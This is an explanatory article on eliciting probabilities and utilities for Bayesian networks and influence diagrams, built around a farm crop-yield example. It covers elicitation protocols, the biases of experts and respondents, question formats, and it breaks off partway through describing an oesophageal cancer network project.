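# Eliciting probabilities for Bayesian networks, and applying the same methods to utilities

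## What has to be elicited: probabilities, utilities and the graphs that organise them

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables together with the probabilities that connect them. Each node stands for one variable, such as rainfall or crop yield. An arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the child's probabilities may depend on the parent's state, and the arrows never form a cycle. Modellers can enter observations of some variables and calculate revised probabilities for the rest, which is why they use these networks in fields such as medicine, environmental risk assessment and cyber security.

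Where records are sparse, the probabilities have to come from people. Elicitation means using structured questions to get a numerical judgement from a person. The expert is the person whose beliefs supply the probabilities, and the facilitator prepares and asks the questions. Using a network to choose between actions also requires utilities, which are numbers that express how good each outcome is to someone. The respondent is the person whose preferences supply the utilities, and may or may not also be the expert. Facilitators have many procedures for eliciting probabilities, and the question is which of them also work for utilities.

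### The conditional probability table

Take a farm where crop yield (low, medium or high) depends on soil (poor, fair or good), rainfall (low, normal or heavy) and pests (few, some or many). Soil, rainfall and pests each have an arrow to yield. The conditional probability table (CPT) for yield has one row for each combination of the parents' states, and each row is a complete probability distribution over the three yields. Three of the rows, with invented numbers, might look like this:

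| Soil | Rainfall | Pests | Low yield | Medium yield | High yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | normal | few | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| good | normal | many | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| poor | low | many | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Three parents with three states each make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rows. The three entries in a row must sum to one, so the last follows from the other two, which leaves 27 × 2 = 54 free probabilities. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the general count. For a child with r states whose n parents have s₁, s₂, …, sₙ states, it is

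(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (r − 1).

The number of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of parents. If an agronomist decides that sowing date (early, normal or late) matters too, the table grows to 81 rows and 162 free probabilities, and a fifth three-state parent would bring the total to 486. Using finer states can add fewer probabilities than adding a parent. A fourth category of yield adds only 27 to the original 54, but splitting each of the three original parents into five states gives 125 rows and 250 probabilities.

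Real models quickly reach these sizes. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2010), in *Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, describe a single node for the cost of a course of treatment, with five states and five three-state parents, whose table has 972 free probabilities. They report that a formal interview can take up to thirty minutes per number. At that rate the farm's yield table would take 27 hours, and the version with sowing date would take 81. Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, also warn that repeated probability judgements can cause fatigue and inconsistency.

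The missing arrows in a graph reduce the number of probabilities to elicit. Suppose the farm's income (low, medium or high) depends directly on yield alone. Rainfall then affects income only through yield, so learning the rainfall adds no information about income once the yield is known. The income table has 3 rows instead of the 81 it would have if soil, rainfall and pests were also its parents. The whole network of five variables has 66 free probabilities: 54 for yield, 6 for income, and 2 each for soil, rainfall and pests, which have no parents. A single unstructured table over all 243 combinations would have 242. Experts can usually help to draw such a graph without much difficulty, but Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, calls obtaining the numbers a far harder task.

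Records are often too sparse to supply the probabilities on their own. The simplest way to use them is to divide, for each row of the table, the number of seasons with each yield by the number of seasons in that row. Thirty years of records spread over 27 rows average about one season per row, and the rarer combinations would have none. The records must also cover all the parents together and define them as the model does. Drury and colleagues use a network of cardiovascular risk whose builders had 205,087 health records to learn from, but few fields have anything comparable. They also cite a review of networks for environmental risk in which, of 69 models with a stated source for their numbers, 18 relied on experts without learning from data and 41 combined the two. In a similar review of 44 ecosystem models, only 8 used data alone.

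### Utility and expected utility

A complete set of probabilities still recommends no action. To choose between spraying the crop and leaving it alone, the farmer also has to weigh what might result. A utility is a number for an outcome, chosen so that the probability-weighted average of the numbers ranks the options as the respondent does. That average is the expected utility. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives it as

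EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + p(S₂) · u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ) · u(Oₘ),

where S₁ to Sₘ are the possible states of the world and each O is the outcome of action A in that state. Thoma's example is a person who wonders whether to live on a boat for a year. A year on a seaworthy boat has utility 200, a year on a leaky one 20, and staying at home 100. If the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, and the boat wins. At a 40% chance the figure is 92 and home wins. The answer changes at about 44%, and that threshold depends entirely on the utilities.

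In *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, Simon French (2025) quotes Dennis Lindley's summary of the classical Bayesian position, which is to describe every uncertainty by probabilities and the worth of every consequence by utilities, then choose the act with the highest expected utility. French accepts utilities but disputes that probabilities can capture every uncertainty, because some uncertainty is about how well the model matches the world.

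The figures 200, 20 and 100 mean nothing singly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. (Finding that chance is the job of a question type called the standard gamble.) Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must be 0.75. Set them at 1 and 5 instead, and Bangkok must be 4, still three quarters of the way up. The new scale is the old one multiplied by 4 with 1 added:

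u′ = 4u + 1.

Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each transforms every expected utility in the same way, so the ranking of options does not change. The zero point and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Other renumberings can change which gamble has the higher average, even when they keep the outcomes in order. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but lifts the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average. A respondent's ranking of the outcomes is therefore not enough to settle a choice under uncertainty.

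Suppose the farmer's utility function depends on three attributes: income (low, medium or high), workload (light, moderate or heavy) and soil health at the end of the season (worse, unchanged or better), which is distinct from the soil in which the crop started. Three attributes with three levels each make 27 outcomes. The best is high income, light work and better soil, and the worst is low income, heavy work and worse soil. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so the facilitator can set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, which leaves 25 numbers for the farmer to supply.

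The CPT and the utility table grow in the same way, but the number of values to elicit differs slightly from the number of entries. The CPT needs one fewer value per row, because the probabilities in each row must sum to one, and the utility table needs two fewer in total.

| Parents or attributes (three levels each) | CPT rows | Free probabilities (three-state child) | Outcomes | Free utilities |
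|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 27 | 25 |
| 4 | 81 | 162 | 81 | 79 |
| 5 | 243 | 486 | 243 | 241 |

A justified assumption about structure reduces the free numbers in both columns, but without one the facilitator has to ask for all of them. Although there are fewer utilities than probabilities to elicit, Bielza and colleagues call utility elicitation "innately harder". Different techniques can produce very different results from the same person, the answers are often inconsistent, and people need training before they can answer at all. Utility functions can also be large. In their model of neonatal jaundice, built for a large public hospital in Madrid, the utility function over six attributes has 5,400 parameters, and comparing every pair of outcomes would take 14,577,300 questions.

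### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram holds both probabilities and utilities in one graph. It is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions, drawn as rectangles, and for utilities, drawn as diamonds. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date its invention to the mid-1970s and recall that it replaced awkward work on decision trees. Their original paper, *Influence Diagrams* (reprinted in a journal in 2005), presents the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can read.

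In the farm example, the rectangle is the choice of whether to spray. It has arrows to pests, income (spray costs money), workload and soil health. Income, workload and soil health have arrows to the diamond, which holds the table of 27 utilities. Another arrow, from soil to the decision, has a different meaning. Bielza and colleagues explain that an arrow into a decision node marks what the decision maker knows when choosing. Here the farmer has the result of a soil test but does not yet know the season's rainfall.

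Solving the diagram means finding the farmer's best choice for each soil quality. For poor soil, the software calculates the probability of each of the 27 outcomes if the farmer sprays, multiplies each probability by the outcome's utility and adds up the products. It does the same for not spraying, then picks the choice with the higher total. Repeating this for fair and good soil completes a policy, which might include spraying on good soil but not on poor soil. Each product combines a probability that depends on the expert's answers with a utility from the respondent, so a bad figure from either person can change the recommendation.

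### Beliefs, preferences and who can answer for them

An agronomist who gives a 0.7 chance of high yield on good soil, with normal rain and few pests, is making a claim about the world. One poor harvest does not refute it, but over many seasons and many such judgements the facilitator can check calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities agree with how often the events occur. This check is often impossible in practice. Renooij points out that the events in a network are frequently unobservable, and a combination such as poor soil, heavy rain and many pests may occur only once in a generation. Even then, the facilitator can test the agronomist on related questions whose answers are on record.

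A utility cannot be checked in this way. If the farmer gives medium income, light work and unchanged soil a utility of 0.75, no harvest will show that the correct figure was 0.6. The farmer's later choices are the obvious substitute, but how well they serve depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view popular among economists, on which a preference is a choice or a disposition to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists hold that it is a judgement which explains the choice. On the economists' view, later choices test a stated utility, but imperfectly, because they also depend on what the farmer expects to happen. On the other view, a farmer who rated soil health highly and then exhausted the land may have misreported the preference, changed it, or acted against it, and the choice alone cannot show which. Perkusich and colleagues faced this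 difficulty when they compared their networks with options that a software organisation had picked in past meetings, and they treat those picks as "decisions rather than objective measurements of value".

People may not have a settled preference to report. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments and describes the view that people often construct their preferences while answering. Methods that should in theory give the same answer give systematically different ones, and sometimes rank the options differently. The answers need not be arbitrary, however. A farmer surely preferred more income to less before anyone asked, but finer trade-offs, such as how much extra work a better soil is worth, are likely to form during the interview. If two phrasings of a question produce utilities of 0.6 and 0.75 for the same outcome, only the farmer can decide between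 them. Wording can shift probabilities too, but if two phrasings produce 0.5 and 0.7 for the same event, at most one is well calibrated, and enough observations could in principle show which.

Unlike utilities, probabilities also share a scale across people. A probability of 0.7 means the same thing from one agronomist as from another. Two farmers who both give an outcome a utility of 0.75 have each placed it between their own worst and best outcomes, and that range may run from ruin to great success for one but only from bad to slightly less bad for the other.

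Because the two kinds of question differ in this way, different people are entitled to answer them. Dias, Morton and Quigley, in *Elicitation*, assign matters of fact to subject experts and matters of value to decision makers or stakeholders. An agronomist can say how likely a high yield is, but is not entitled to decide how much extra work the farmer should accept for it. The farmer may well be the best expert on pests in those fields, and would then answer both kinds of question.

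The respondent is harder to identify outside a one-owner farm. French (2024), in *Whose Judgement?*, argues that statistical, risk and decision analyses may require uncertainties and preferences from different people, and that one model may combine several people's judgements. In the jaundice project, doctors and parents built the list of objectives together. That seems right, because the list included both injuries from treatment and the separation of mother and baby. Doctors know how likely the injuries are, while parents have the stronger claim to say how bad the separation is. For public policy, the respondents can be members of the public. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums in West Germany in which laypeople supplied the values for long-term energy policy and experts supplied the factual assessments. The participants were comfortable with the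 procedure, but the values it elicited conflicted substantially with those they had expressed informally, and they had to decide for themselves which to keep.

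## Preparing the people and the questions, and the biases to expect

If a facilitator simply asks an agronomist for the chance of a high yield, the answer may depend on the wording of the question, other figures the agronomist has just heard, and what the agronomist stands to gain. Facilitators therefore follow protocols for preparing the person and the questions.

Bielza and colleagues call the protocol from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California the most influential. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, described the institute's practice, and Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, set it out at length. The interview has five phases:

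1. Motivate: the facilitator builds rapport, explains what the answers are for, and looks for reasons why the expert might misreport.
2. Structure: the two agree on an exact definition of the uncertain quantity.
3. Condition: the facilitator gets the expert thinking about the relevant evidence and tries to counter biases.
4. Encode: the expert answers the questions that yield the probabilities.
5. Verify: the facilitator checks that the probabilities match what the expert believes.

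Renooij gives five stages for eliciting probabilities for Bayesian networks: select and motivate the expert, train the expert, structure the questions, elicit and document the judgements, and verify the results. The questions are partly structured in advance because the graph already fixes which combinations of conditions to ask about.

Both protocols are for probabilities and aim to limit bias. Staël von Holstein and Matheson define a bias as a discrepancy between a person's answer and an accurate description of what that person knows. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between a person's answer and the answer that a formal rule requires. The second definition is easier to apply to utilities, because a farmer may have no settled preference to describe, but a facilitator can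 still notice when two of the farmer's answers break a rule.

### Choosing and motivating people

Renooij recommends asking an expert who helped draw the graph, since a newcomer may understand a variable differently. Renooij also cites research suggesting that about three experts is the best number. The farmer is still the respondent for the farm, whatever the farmer's expertise.

The facilitator then has to find out whether anyone has a reason to distort their answers. Staël von Holstein and Matheson describe a project manager who overstates a project's performance to protect its funding, and a sales manager who understates future sales because beating a forecast looks good. An expert may also hide doubts because people in that position are expected to know. Renooij recommends explaining that the facilitator wants an honest assessment, not a promise.

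Other experts hold back because they fear that someone will check their numbers. Renooij advises telling them that there are no right or wrong answers, since a probability only has to represent what they know. This reassurance suits a farmer's preferences even better, because no later event can contradict them. It also helps to say that the first answers can be rough, because a sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see whether the conclusion changes, will show which answers need refining.

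Respondents can still skew their answers towards an option they favour. A farmer who has already decided to spray might give income a high weight and soil health a low one so that the analysis supports spraying. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list this bias for probabilities, utilities and weights, though they found only anecdotal evidence of it. Organisations can guard against it among experts by excluding anyone with a stake in the result. That rule can't be applied to respondents like the farmer, who are asked because they have a stake. The remaining option is to interview several stakeholders with different priorities, where there are several, and see whether the recommendation changes.

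Preferences can also distort probabilities. In wishful thinking, wanting an outcome makes it seem more likely. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite evidence from games of chance, experts' forecasts and large technology projects, whose planners significantly underestimated the costs. Caution can have the opposite effect, as when risk assessors deliberately choose pessimistic estimates of environmental harm. A farmer who is both expert and respondent could make either error, and perhaps also be subject to an illusion of control. Renooij notes that people value a lottery ticket more if they picked it themselves, although its chance of winning is the same.

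Imaginary bets can expose a biased answer. If an agronomist thinks the yield is as likely to be above 7 tonnes per hectare as below it, the same prize should be equally attractive whether it is offered for "above" or "below". According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most experts strongly prefer one side, and it is then easy to persuade them to move the midpoint. The check has no direct counterpart for utilities, because a bet needs an event that will settle it.

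### Defining variables and objectives

"High yield" can mean different things to a farmer and a grain merchant. Staël von Holstein and Matheson test a definition by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the future but can't read the facilitator's mind. If the clairvoyant could give the value without asking for clarification, the definition is good enough. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask about the kind of wheat, the amount, the date, the exchange, and whether to report the buying or selling price. "The closing price of 10,000 bushels in Chicago on 30 June 1980" passes. On the farm, "high yield" might become "at least 8 tonnes of winter wheat per hectare, averaged over the north field, at the 2027 harvest".

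Experts need these definitions in front of them during the interview. *Developing a Methodology for Eliciting Subjective Probability Estimates During Expert Evaluations* (Wiegmann, 2005) describes a workbook for aviation safety experts that links the name of every accident precursor and safety product to its definition.

The expert should normally choose the unit. An oil specialist may think in barrels or in tank cars, and the facilitator can convert the answers afterwards. A badly chosen scale can cause errors. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that a scale marked in millions usually leads to underestimates when the true value is likely to be in billions.

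Experts may also have conditions in mind that the question leaves out. Someone forecasting sales might keep wondering whether a competitor will launch a similar product, and should then give one forecast for each case. In a network, if the agronomist keeps replying that yield depends on irrigation, irrigation should be added as a parent of yield, although even a yes-or-no variable would double the yield table from 54 free probabilities to 108. Experts may also leave some assumptions unstated. They may ignore strikes, wars or currency crises because they do not feel responsible for predicting them, so the facilitator should ask about such assumptions and write them down.

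For preferences, the facilitator starts with objectives instead of variables. According to Bielza and colleagues, the usual procedure is to build a hierarchy that divides a broad aim, such as a good farming life, into narrower ones, such as income and free time. People find it surprisingly hard to list their own objectives, and tend to name those that come easily to mind. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people produced fuller lists when researchers gave them general categories and challenged them to think of more. Other prompts include writing a wish list and taking another stakeholder's point of view. Listing too many objectives does little harm, because the respondent can later give the unimportant ones a weight of zero, whereas the analysis can't correct for an objective that nobody mentioned.

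Each objective then needs an attribute to measure it, and the clairvoyant test applies here too. "Heavy workload" could mean more than 60 hours a week from April to September. A clairvoyant could report those hours, but would have to ask the farmer how bad they are.

The attribute should measure as directly as possible what the farmer cares about. People tend to give too much weight to an attribute that merely contributes to the objective, which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call proxy bias. Their example is a power plant's emissions, which are easier to measure than the resulting damage to health. They recommend modelling the link from the proxy to the real objective and asking for weights only on the objective. In an influence diagram, that link can be a chance node. An expert can then say how emissions affect health, and the respondent only has to say how much health matters.

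### Biases in judging probabilities

Staël von Holstein and Matheson explain bias in general with the example of how people judge distance. People rely partly on haze, because distant objects usually look hazier, so they overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them when the sky is clear. Few people realise that they are using haze, and those who do still see a hazy object as further away. Judgements of probability rest on similar short cuts, which psychologists call heuristics.

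One bias is availability, which makes an event seem more probable if examples come easily to mind. Plane crashes make headlines more often than car crashes, so people overestimate the chance of a plane crash and underestimate the chance of a car crash. An agronomist who spent last summer fighting an aphid outbreak may likewise overestimate the chance of many pests. The SRI manual recommends asking the expert to imagine looking back from a future in which the expected event did not happen, and to explain why. Working out an explanation brings other evidence to mind.

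Anchoring occurs when people start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, tested this on people attending training courses. They learned that 18.8 million people in the 2011 census of England and Wales had answered the religion question with something other than Christian. O'Hagan asked for the probability that more than 8 million of these people were Muslim, and the probability that more than 2 million were. Roughly 90 participants, chosen at random within each course, answered the 8 million question first, and a similar number answered the 2 million question first. Those who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities for both questions. The pattern held in all ten courses, except for a single reversal in one. The participants were not a random sample of any population, but because they were randomly allocated, the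 order of the questions is the likely cause of the difference.

In a CPT interview, the expert's answer for one row can become an anchor for the next. For a variable with two states, "fifty-fifty" is a natural starting point even without a previous answer.

With the representativeness heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a type. In a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that Renooij describes, participants read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation, and were told that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The description gives no clue to Dick's profession, so the probability that he is an engineer should stay at 30%, but the median answer was 50%. This error, ignoring how common each type is, is called base-rate neglect. Staël von Holstein and Matheson suspect that giving too little weight to such general information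 is the most important error in intuitive judgement.

Networks offer some protection, because the facilitator can ask for the base rate and the evidence separately. Suppose an agronomist says that many pests occur in 10% of seasons, and that early leaf damage appears in 80% of those seasons and in 20% of the others. Someone who sees leaf damage might think an outbreak almost certain. The software calculates

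(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

The agronomist never has to combine the two kinds of information mentally.

Overconfidence means expressing more certainty than one's knowledge supports. O'Hagan reports that when researchers asked for ranges with a 95% chance of containing the true value, sometimes as few as 65% of the ranges did. Part of this shortfall may come from the choice of questions, because researchers may pick quantities that interest them because the values are surprising. A surprising value would show up as an error shared by all the participants. *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, a recent experiment, set aside such shared errors in its analysis and still found that participants' stated certainty was too high.

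People may also treat "95%" as a loose way of saying "very likely". O'Hagan asked course participants about a taxi journey that would take 33 minutes in usual traffic. They gave one time they were 95% confident would be enough, and another they were "almost sure" would be enough. Whichever question came first, the answers to it averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people do not easily distinguish a 5% risk from a smaller one. In a CPT, overconfidence produces entries too close to 0 or 1, and Renooij notes that people find such extreme probabilities hard to assess.

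The choice of states also affects the answers, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. In an experiment on why a car might fail to start, one group assigned probabilities to seven categories of cause. Another group saw only the first three, with everything else under "all other problems", and gave those three higher probabilities on average. O'Hagan found a similar effect in a small sample of people asked how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. They gave "less than 60" an average probability of 0.077 when it was a single category, but a total of 0.104 when it was split in two. Dividing "low yield" into "low" and "very low" could therefore make a poor harvest look more likely without any new evidence.

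### Biases in weighting attributes

Weights suffer from the same tendency. A common form of utility function scores each attribute from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results:

u = w₁ × income score + w₂ × workload score + w₃ × soil score.

The weights sum to one, and each expresses how much it is worth to move that attribute from its worst level to its best. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite evidence that people give attributes weights that are too similar, and that an attribute gains weight when the analyst divides it into parts. In the extreme case, a farmer who weights three attributes equally gives soil health 1/3. If the facilitator replaces soil health with fertility, structure and erosion, each of the five attributes gets 1/5, and soil's total weight rises to 3/5. Some researchers have criticised the design of the splitting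 experiments, but it still seems prudent to describe all the objectives in similar detail.

Another error, range insensitivity, has no real counterpart in probabilities. A weight covers the whole distance from worst to best, so it should grow when that distance grows. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes an experiment by Fischer in which people compared jobs with salaries from $25,000 to $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of holiday. When people simply assigned weights, doubling the range of holidays did not increase its judged importance. If someone gives the holiday range half the weight of the salary range, and value rises steadily with days and dollars, then 10 extra days are worth $5,000, or $500 a day. With the wider range and the same weight, 20 extra days are worth $5,000, or only $250 a day, although the person's circumstances have not changed.

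The problem also affects willingness to pay. Baron also cites a study of car safety devices in which people would pay only 20% more on average to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the benefit was three times as large.

The size of the total sum has a similar influence. Baron asked 53 people, most of them students, how much they would pay to shorten the journey to a shop. Their answers implied that saving an hour was worth about $16 when they were buying a $90 CD player and about $29 when they were buying a $270 television. For the same reason, a farmer might accept an extra week's work for $1,000 on a small contract but not on a large one.

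### Shared and separate biases

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt sort biases by the task they affect and by how hard they are to correct. People can correct an easy bias by using logic or breaking the question into parts. For example, most people will change their answer once they see why a combination of two events cannot be more likely than either alone. A hard bias tends to persist despite logic, training and tools, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt put all motivational biases in this group.

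| Bias | Affects probabilities | Affects utilities or weights | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | yes | yes | hard |
| Availability | yes (vivid events seem likelier) | yes (people overlook less obvious objectives) | hard |
| Even spreading and splitting | yes | yes | hard |
| Favouring a preferred option | yes | yes | hard |
| Wishful thinking | yes | no | hard |
| Overconfidence | yes | no | hard |
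| Base-rate neglect | yes | no | easy |
| Range insensitivity | no | yes | hard |
| Proxy bias | no | yes | hard |
| Counting money already spent | no | yes | easy |

Gamble questions add distortions of their own to utilities, such as an exaggerated liking for certainty.

The utility column omits overconfidence because a utility has no true value that could fall outside a stated range. A farmer can still be too sure of giving the same answer next week, and asking again then would show this. The easy corrections also depend on the respondent accepting them. A farmer who accepts that only future costs matter can leave out the money already spent on a sprayer, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt acknowledge that people may still be influenced by it.

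### Training and tests of debiasing

Training usually combines an explanation of biases with practice. Renooij recommends practising on events whose frequencies the facilitator can look up, from the network's own field where possible, so that experts can compare their answers with the truth. The facilitator should also take care that frequent mistakes do not discourage the experts. *Assessing expected utility and profitability to support decision-making for disease control strategies* describes a plant disease project in which experts answered each practice question with a range they were 90% sure contained the correct answer. After every round they looked at the correct answers, explained how they chose their ranges and discussed what had gone wrong.

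Feedback of this kind may explain why some professionals judge uncertainty well. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that weather forecasters' probabilities are particularly well calibrated, and argues that the frequency and kind of feedback affect overconfidence. In the geopolitical tournaments that *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes, online training made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate each year than untrained ones. The training also taught techniques such as comparing an event with several classes of similar events, so the improvement can't be credited to warnings about bias alone.

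The evidence from elicitation itself is thinner. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* calls training essential, but finds only weak evidence in its field that training reduces anchoring and overconfidence. Many projects do not report training their experts. Only one of four British drug appraisals reviewed in *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* mentioned it. A short online course with three practice questions and feedback raised scores on a reasoning test, according to *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, but higher scores do not guarantee better probabilities.

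Telling people about a bias seems to achieve little by itself, at least for overconfidence. Renooij says that awareness "might help". Montibeller and von Winterfeldt judge the tools for correcting overconfidence to have had limited success, and point to better results from changing the question. In two experiments, people were less overconfident when asked for the probability of a given value than when asked for the value that matches a given probability. For a harvest, the first question might be how likely it is to fall below 8 tonnes, and the second might be what yield it has a 75% chance of falling below. Filling in a CPT already involves the first kind of question, because the states are fixed and the expert supplies only their probabilities.

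Measures beyond a warning can also reduce anchoring. People adjusted further from an anchor when researchers asked them to think of reasons that conflicted with it, and this worked for judgements of value too. To counter the tendency to spread probabilities or weights evenly, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend ranking the states or attributes first, then asking how many times more probable one state is than another, or how many times more weight one attribute should have.

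Better questions also reduce range insensitivity. In Fischer's experiment, people's weights came closer to the required doubling when they compared the two ranges directly, a method called swing weighting. For example, they might judge the step from 5 to 25 days off to be worth a fifth of the step from $25,000 to $35,000. People also did better when they adjusted one range until the two mattered equally. Some insensitivity remained, and Baron and Greene later reduced it further by letting people choose both ranges themselves.

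A farmer cannot practise on preferences with known answers, but much of the rest of the training still applies. *Health Opportunity Costs* describes a session in which experts learned the purpose of the exercise, the quantities involved, the common biases and the method of answering. A respondent could learn these too. Feedback has to come from checking the answers against each other instead of against facts. Suppose a patient rates losing the sight of one eye as 0.3 as bad as total blindness, and total blindness as 0.5 as bad as death. Losing the sight of one eye should then be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 as bad as death. People's direct answers often fail this test. When Baron and others asked people to resolve such conflicts, they raised no serious objections, and different ways of measuring their utilities then agreed more closely. However, a consistent set of answers can still misrepresent what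 someone wants.

Conditioning is riskier with preferences for a similar reason. An agronomist who is reminded of past harvests has more evidence about the world, but reminding a farmer what a 60-hour week feels like may help create the preference that the facilitator then records. It therefore seems wise to describe each attribute's attractions as fully as its drawbacks.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt find that researchers have tested few of the accepted practices in controlled experiments. They call the field "virtually unexplored" for motivational biases. The main exception is scoring rules, which reward experts according to how well their probabilities match what happens. Tests of these rules have given mixed results, largely because the rules barely penalise moderate errors. Scoring rules cannot reward accurate utilities.

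### Running the interview

Renooij recommends having two facilitators if possible, partly to show the expert that the task matters. The facilitators explain the questions, repeat a warning where a bias seems likely, and record remarks that do not fit the answer sheet. An agronomist might say that every probability in one row should be 10 percentage points higher than in another, or that a parent makes no difference in some conditions. Such remarks can supply missing numbers or show that the graph needs to change. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* points out that written reasons can also reveal a bias that is not apparent from the numbers. For a farmer's utilities, the reasons may be the only evidence that the farmer understood the question as intended.

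The facilitators must also avoid coaching, above all with utilities, where no later harvest can expose an answer that really came from them.

Sessions should last no more than an hour, because answering is more tiring than asking. The full SRI protocol can take thirty minutes per number, so the 66 probabilities in the farm's network could need 33 sessions. If utilities took as long, the farmer's 25 could need another 13.

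The SRI protocol was not meant for so many numbers. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise using it only for quantities that a sensitivity analysis has shown to be important, and accept that a brief interview is sometimes enough. Renooij's version for networks starts with quick, rough answers for the whole model and then returns to the ones that matter most. The same approach makes sense for utilities, since a rough figure is good enough if no plausible change to it would alter the farmer's best choice.

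## Asking for a single probability

To get quick, rough answers for a whole network, a facilitator needs questions that an expert can answer in seconds. Such a question can be asked in several ways, which lead to different errors. An example is asking the agronomist for the probability of a high yield given good soil, normal rain and few pests.

### Scales, frequencies, wheels and bets

The simplest method uses a line labelled 0, 50 and 100. The agronomist marks a point on the line, and the facilitator measures its position. Renooij notes that experts dislike giving numbers for their beliefs, because a number implies more accuracy than they think they can offer. Marking a line avoids this and takes little time. However, people tend to favour the middle of the line, and if they mark several answers on one line, they tend to space them evenly, whatever they believe. It is also hard to distinguish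 a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance on the line.

A frequency question asks the agronomist to imagine 100 such seasons and say how many would bring a high yield. This can prevent some errors of logic. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate with a history of political protest. Most thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description, most people gave the smaller number for feminist bank tellers. Counting also makes it easier to notice when the answers for low, medium and high yields add up to more than 100. The method fails when the expert cannot picture 100 cases.

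A probability wheel is a disc with a red section, a green section and a spinning pointer. The facilitator asks whether a high yield is more or less likely than the pointer landing on red, then adjusts the red section until the agronomist finds them equally likely. If red then covers 70% of the disc, the agronomist's probability of a high yield is 0.7. The wheel helps experts who have no clear feeling for numbers, but some will estimate the share of red, which may bring back the biases of a direct answer. Very small sections are hard to tell apart, and adjusting the wheel is slow.

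Bets also let the facilitator infer a probability from choices. Suppose a ticket pays $10,000 if the yield is high and $1 if it is not, and the agronomist finds the ticket exactly as good as $7,000 for certain. That sum is the ticket's certainty equivalent. If the agronomist values tickets by their average payout, then

7,000 = 10,000p + 1 × (1 − p),

and p is about 0.70. An agronomist who dislikes risk might settle for $5,500 instead. The formula would then give 0.55, although the belief about the harvest is the same.

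The facilitator can remove this error by comparing two lotteries with the same prizes, say a two-week holiday and a chocolate bar. One lottery pays the holiday if the yield is high. The other pays it with a probability p, which the facilitator varies until the agronomist finds the lotteries equally good. If q is the agronomist's probability of a high yield, then at that point

p · u(holiday) + (1 − p) · u(chocolate) = q · u(holiday) + (1 − q) · u(chocolate),

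which simplifies to

(p − q) × (u(holiday) − u(chocolate)) = 0.

As long as the agronomist prefers the holiday, p must equal q, and the facilitator does not need to know either utility. This assumes that the holiday is worth as much after a bad harvest as after a good one. Such bets are hard to learn and take a long time.

The slower methods have a reputation for precision, but Renooij reports that some researchers doubt it. Renooij also knew of no systematic comparison of the methods for Bayesian networks.

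### The oesophageal cancer project

Researchers at Utrecht University, working with two doctors from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, tried most of these methods on a large network for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) reports that the hospital's standard rules led to a good response in 75% of patients, while the rest developed complications of varying severity. The network had over 70 variables and more than 4,000 probabilities. The team started with the part that describes the tumour and its spread, which had about 40 variables and 1,000 probabilities.

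Published research was little help, because a paper might report that 70% of patients with the disease smoked, when the network needed the chance that a smoker would develop it. The hospital's records covered too few patients to supply the probabilities, so the team saved those records for testing the network later.

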